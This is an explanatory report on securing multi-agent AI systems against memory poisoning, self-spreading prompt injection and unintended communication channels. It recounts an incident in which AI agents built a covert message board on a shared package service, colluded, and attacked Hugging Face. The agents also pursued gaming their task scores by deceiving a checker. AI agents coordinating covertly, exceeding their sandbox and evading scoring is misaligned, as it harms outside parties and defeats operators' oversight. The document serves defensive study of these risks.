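Review before writing means that a person or program approves a memory entry before the agent can use it. Ana could easily review a few new notes a week, but reviewing every extracted fact would risk causing the same fatigue as other approval requests. Models are inconsistent reviewers. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any potential risk, it caught 123 of 135 attacks on one hospital agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. With a narrower instruction, it caught 131 of the 135 attacks on the hospital agent but none of the 135 attacks on a shopping agent.

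Das and colleagues mention another kind of check, A-MemGuard, which compares related memories when an agent retrieves them and looks for disagreement. The copies that Yang and colleagues observed could weaken this defence, because a false entry with five copies might outweigh a correct one in the comparison.

Expiry deletes entries after a fixed time. Like a smaller store, it limits how many sessions a poisoned note can reach, but it can't prevent harm that comes quickly. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can act immediately before the victim does. A copy must inherit its original's expiry date, or an instruction could stay in memory indefinitely by being saved again every few weeks.

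Rollback restores memory to an earlier state. If the company keeps daily snapshots and discovers the false account number in April, it can restore the notes from before invoice 418, but it loses everything the assistant has learned since. Source labels let the company remove only the entries that came from the invoice, including copies and summaries, since deleting the original note alone would not be enough.

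Some memory systems also need to keep old versions of their entries. Mem0 reconciles new facts with old ones and resolves contradictions, so a false account number might replace the correct one. Without the old version, removing the false entry would leave no number at all. Jing and colleagues add that rollback is much harder when several agents share memory, because other agents may have acted on the poisoned entry and saved their own conclusions before anyone discovers it.

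## Isolating messages between agents

Agents that share no memory can still spread a false conclusion by sending it to each other. In the accounts-payable company, the research agent reports to the assistant by message. Suppose the assistant receives a message that supplier 88 has changed banks and its new account ends in 0417. Before the assistant uses that number, the company needs to know whether the message came from the research agent, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether it is safe to act on.

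Cryptography can show who sent a message and whether it was altered. The research agent signs its message with a private key, and the assistant's software checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody without the private key wrote the message or changed a single digit. Encryption also stops outsiders from reading it. But neither signatures nor encryption show where the research agent found the number, so a false number from a fraudster's web page would still carry a valid signature.

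A message can be unsafe even when everything in it is true. An accurate report of where to find an administrator's password could lead another agent to use that password. A genuine request to pay invoice 311 becomes harmful if an attacker records it and sends it again. The copy's signature is still valid, so systems that sign messages usually add a serial number or an expiry time to catch repeats.

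If two agents encrypt their messages and only they hold the keys, the operator's monitoring software can't read what they send. The operator can avoid this by routing messages through a gateway that decrypts, records and re-encrypts them.

### ASI07, ASI08 and the A2A protocol

Aikido attributes OWASP's ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, to messages that are not "authenticated, encrypted, or semantically validated". The controls it lists are mutual TLS (an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity), signed messages, replay protection, and authenticated ways for agents to find each other. None of these provides semantic validation, which means checking whether a message's content makes sense, so a company could adopt all four and still make a fraudulent payment.

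TechRepublic notes that an error in one agent can be enough to start ASI08, Cascading Failures, so this risk doesn't require an attacker or a forged message. If the research agent misreads a price in yen as dollars, the assistant might hold a payment, a forecasting agent might predict a cash shortage, and a purchasing agent might stop ordering stock, even if every message between them carries a valid signature.

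Aikido names Agent2Agent (A2A) among the channels that need protection. Google introduced this open protocol in 2025 to give agents from different companies a common way to exchange tasks and results. An agent publishes a card listing its skills, address and accepted login methods. Another agent obtains a credential by one of those methods and sends it with each request over an encrypted web connection. The receiving service can then check who is calling, and the caller can check that it has reached the right server.

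A2A leaves the receiver to decide what the caller may ask for and whether to trust what the caller sends. It also lets agents work together without showing each other their memory, tools or reasoning. This helps isolation, but the receiver normally can't see what the sender read before replying.

### Experiments on spread and defence

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an injected prompt that copies itself from one agent to the next. The prompt contains instructions to do something harmful and to repeat the prompt in the agent's output. The next agent receives that output as another agent's work. In the paper's experiments, the prompt spread even when agents did not share all their messages with the whole group.

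Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, labels a message as coming from another agent. They report that it significantly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards. Those safeguards matter because Ye and colleagues later found that how text sounds influences models more than its label does. A tag is more dependable when ordinary software reads it, for example to block payments that are based on another agent's message.

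*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack specific to multi-agent systems, in four categories, on a six-agent system designed to resemble one in commercial use. Four changes to the system's architecture together cut the success rate of injections from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent.

This is a large improvement, but an average can hide a serious gap. If the 14 attacks carried equal weight, a rate of 4.2 per cent could mean that 13 of them never worked and one still worked 59 per cent of the time. An attacker would soon learn to use that one. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.2 per cent chance of success, 25 attempts would give about a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.958²⁵) of at least one success.

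Jing and colleagues describe a different attack, CORBA, in which a malicious pattern spreads through a network and blocks useful cooperation. They also review systems in which some agents check others, and systems that monitor the network for unusual patterns of spread. Suspicious text can mislead a checking agent, as it can any monitor built on a language model. Jing and colleagues say that isolation between agents and control of execution are among the less systematically studied areas. They want tests of cascading failures to record which boundary failed first and which failed afterwards.

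### Six agents and thirty channels

The number of channels depends on who may send messages to whom. If each of six agents can write to every other, there are 6 × 5 = 30 directed channels, counting each direction separately. If one agent acts as a hub and the other five communicate only with it, there are 5 × 2 = 10. For n agents, the two formulas are:

fully connected: n(n − 1)

one hub: 2(n − 1)

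Connecting 20 agents directly to one another takes 380 one-way channels, while routing all messages through one of them as a hub takes 38. Fewer channels are easier to secure and monitor, but a message from any agent can still reach all the others through the hub.

As an invented example, suppose an agent that reads a malicious message has a 30 per cent chance of obeying it and passing it on. The research agent is already compromised, and the attacker wants to reach the payment agent. In the fully connected system, the research agent can message the payment agent directly, so a single message has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. With a hub, the hub and then the payment agent must both obey the message, so the chance is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent.

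That advantage depends on the agents being fairly resistant. If the chance at each step is 90 per cent, the figures are 90 and 81 per cent, and the hub hardly helps. The hub can also make matters worse if it reads the malicious web page itself, because every other agent is then one step away from a compromised source that it has to listen to. An attack like CORBA could stop all the work by disabling only the hub.

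The company could replace the hub's language model with ordinary software, which cannot be persuaded by the text of a message. But if this software forwards messages unchanged, the payment agent reads the research agent's text directly, and the attacker's chance of success returns to 30 per cent. A hub is useful mainly because it gives the company one place to check every message, so its value depends on what those checks cover.

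### A hub that passes only typed fields

Suppose the hub rejects free text and accepts only messages with two fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Supplier | One of the 2,000 numbers in the supplier file |
| Result of the research | "Match", "no match" or "unclear" |

The research agent can now send only 2,000 × 3 = 6,000 different messages, and none of them contains an instruction to change an account. If a fraudster's web page compromises the research agent, the agent can't pass the page's text to the assistant. It can still falsely report "match" for a supplier whose details don't match. The damage depends on what the assistant does next. If the assistant pays only accounts already on file, a false "match" might lead it to release a payment it should have held, but couldn't redirect the money to account 0417.

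This is close to Jing and colleagues' recommendation that one agent's message should remain a "bounded contribution" to another's work. A signature would also help, because without one an attacker could impersonate the research agent and send the false "match" directly.

The fields also prevent the research agent from reporting much useful information, such as that supplier 88 has merged with a competitor, that the supplier's website copies another company's text, or that a newspaper has accused its director of fraud. The assistant could not ask follow-up questions that nobody had foreseen. The agents also could not do tasks that require exchanging free text, such as negotiating a contract or jointly revising a document.

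A partial solution is to send free text to a person. When the result is "unclear", the hub could show Ana the research agent's explanation without passing it to the assistant. She could be deceived too, but she can telephone the supplier to check. This works if unclear results are rare, but frequent ones would recreate the problem of approval fatigue.

Typed fields also don't prevent hidden communication when both agents want it, because the agents can agree on a code. A choice among 6,000 messages carries about 12.5 bits, so 1,000 messages could carry roughly 250 words. The company could limit how many messages an agent sends and investigate an agent that repeatedly reports on the same suppliers for no reason.

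### Channels that nobody intended

A diagram of permitted messages may leave out other ways for agents to communicate. If all six agents can read and write a shared folder, each can leave a note for any of the others, which restores all 30 paths whatever the hub allows. A comment field in the supplier file would have the same effect.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to keep communication between agents to "intended channels" (practice 1.2), but do not specify which channels to allow or what may pass through them. A company that permits free text between all its agents could argue that it meets the practice because it intended every channel. The practice mainly helps against the shared folder, and only if the operator knows that the folder is a channel.

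The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used a channel of this kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

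### The isolation that OpenAI assumed

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and intended each agent to work alone. OpenAI says every run had its own container, with separate controls on its network connections. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI provided an internal package service, and the containers did not have to contact public sites directly.

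The package service reduced one risk but created another, because many agents shared the same copy of it. According to METR, the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and an agent could leave messages there with only the permissions needed to install packages. Agents in completely separate containers could therefore communicate through a service they were all allowed to use.

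The practice began on 12 May, when an agent in training lacked a file it needed and left a note on the service asking others to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day. OpenAI says the agents built this first board with credentials it had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for help. ExploitGym has 198 tasks (22 per cent) that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The main July board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

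The 1,200 participants were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched, but the shared board linked them all, creating about 1.4 million possible pairs of sender and recipient. Agents also sent each other files by splitting them into fragments. METR counted 5,161 files sent between 7 and 13 July, in nearly a million separate entries. A limit on message length therefore does little to stop agents that are willing to cooperate from exchanging files.

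### What the operator could see

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its own agents to the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
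| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator access | It took the service offline, revoked credentials and restricted requests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | It asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to credentials that Hugging Face had also identified in its own investigation | It stopped the evaluations and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

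OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the channel at least twice before the attack. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the channel's significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

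The July repairs dealt with the compromised service and its credentials but left agents able to communicate through it. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a new copy of the service, which erased the old messages. Evaluations resumed the next day, and agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours of the first runs that METR studied. Deleting the messages could not remove what the research model behind most of the activity had learned. OpenAI notes that this model had been trained while the earlier board existed.

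The incident also shows why an operator should record messages between agents as well as each agent's actions. METR could trace nearly every message to the run it came from, but only afterwards, using about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the board. Somebody watching one agent in July would have seen it fetch and write entries on a package service, but would have needed the combined record to see that hundreds of agents were dividing up an attack.

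### True messages and signed messages

Early on 11 July, one of the agents found a way to obtain data from a Hugging Face server, and a second agent confirmed that it worked and reported this to the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. No outsider had hijacked the agents, so the incident was not a prompt injection. The second agent's message changed the agents' behaviour more than any other. It was accurate, so it would have passed a check on its truth as well as checks on its sender and integrity.

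Agents seem to have joined less because of direct orders than for the opportunity to learn how OpenAI would score their tasks. METR used AI models to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited this opportunity, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping other agents or the group. An agent could give several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, a filter that removed only commands from the messages would not have prevented most agents from joining.

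Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found one agent that judged another's activity malicious and refused to take part, but such doubts very rarely changed what agents did.

On 13 July, the agents discovered the problem that ASI07 describes. One of them admitted it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action. Anyone could use any name on the board, so some agents began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

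The cryptography worked, but the method had two weaknesses. First, nothing outside the board confirmed who owned a key, so a signature showed only that the same key had signed an earlier message. Second, although some agents checked signatures carefully, METR found one that considered checking, ran the script it had received anyway, and then reported that it had acted on signed authority.

Even perfect signatures would not have made anyone safer, because better authentication made the agents' unauthorised cooperation more reliable. METR believes that an important coordinator of that day's hacking developed the signature scheme largely so that agents could trust instructions to proceed, wait or stop.

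### One false belief, hundreds of agents

The board also spread mistakes. Within hours, agents had found a general way to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

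Agents passed this false belief to newcomers, and hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that did not exist. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. This is a clear example of ASI08, for which OWASP's launch announcement named no incident. The failure involved no attacker and began with a reasonable but mistaken reading of a document.

The group's structure helped the belief spread. Every agent could message every other agent, but a few became hubs. One hub sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that hub, sometimes through other agents. A company that allows all 30 channels among its six agents may end up with one agent directing the rest, although nobody gave it that role.

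Activity fell sharply after many runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended at the same time on 12 July. This doesn't establish that removing a few hubs can stop a cascade, because the drop may also have come from the loss of many ordinary participants or from the attack's failure to produce the information that agents wanted.

METR's account of events is stronger than its account of motives. The board's contents covered most of the relevant communication, but OpenAI chose the period for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, though it used free computing credits that it valued at about $400,000. Because the transcripts were often millions of tokens long, it also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read them. Sol's readings often reflected the point of view of the agent in the transcript,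 so an agent's messages can mislead an investigator's model as well as another agent. In one case, Sol's summary did not make clear that an action was malicious, and a second review partly excused the action because the other agents had approved it.

### Finding and closing unintended channels

OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that this training led them to look for partners when the tool was absent. It does not conclude that agents should never communicate. In one training run that contributed to the July model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common. An operator that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this change.

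OpenAI now plans to isolate, restrict or replace the services that high-risk agents share, and to put independent network controls around both the sandbox and the larger cluster of machines. It also plans to train agents to be more cautious about messages from unverified sources. The training may help, but the July agents often correctly identified who had written a message and acted on it anyway.

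Practice 1.2 also recommends single-use infrastructure, which might have helped more in July than a rule about intended channels, because OpenAI already intended its agents to have no channel. If each run had received its own disposable copy of the package service, with no link to a common store, agents in other runs could not have read a note left there. This would take more storage and slow installation, since agents could no longer share downloaded files.

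The accounts-payable company can test for unintended channels by putting one program in the research agent's environment and another in the assistant's. The first writes a random word everywhere it has permission to write, and the second searches everything it can read for that word. If the second program finds the word, the two agents have a channel, and the company can decide whether to close it or check what passes through it.

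The test covers only the places its author thought to search, and a capable agent might find others. Practice 1.9 recommends testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. The company should therefore run any test with AI systems on a copy of its network that has no connection to the real payment service.
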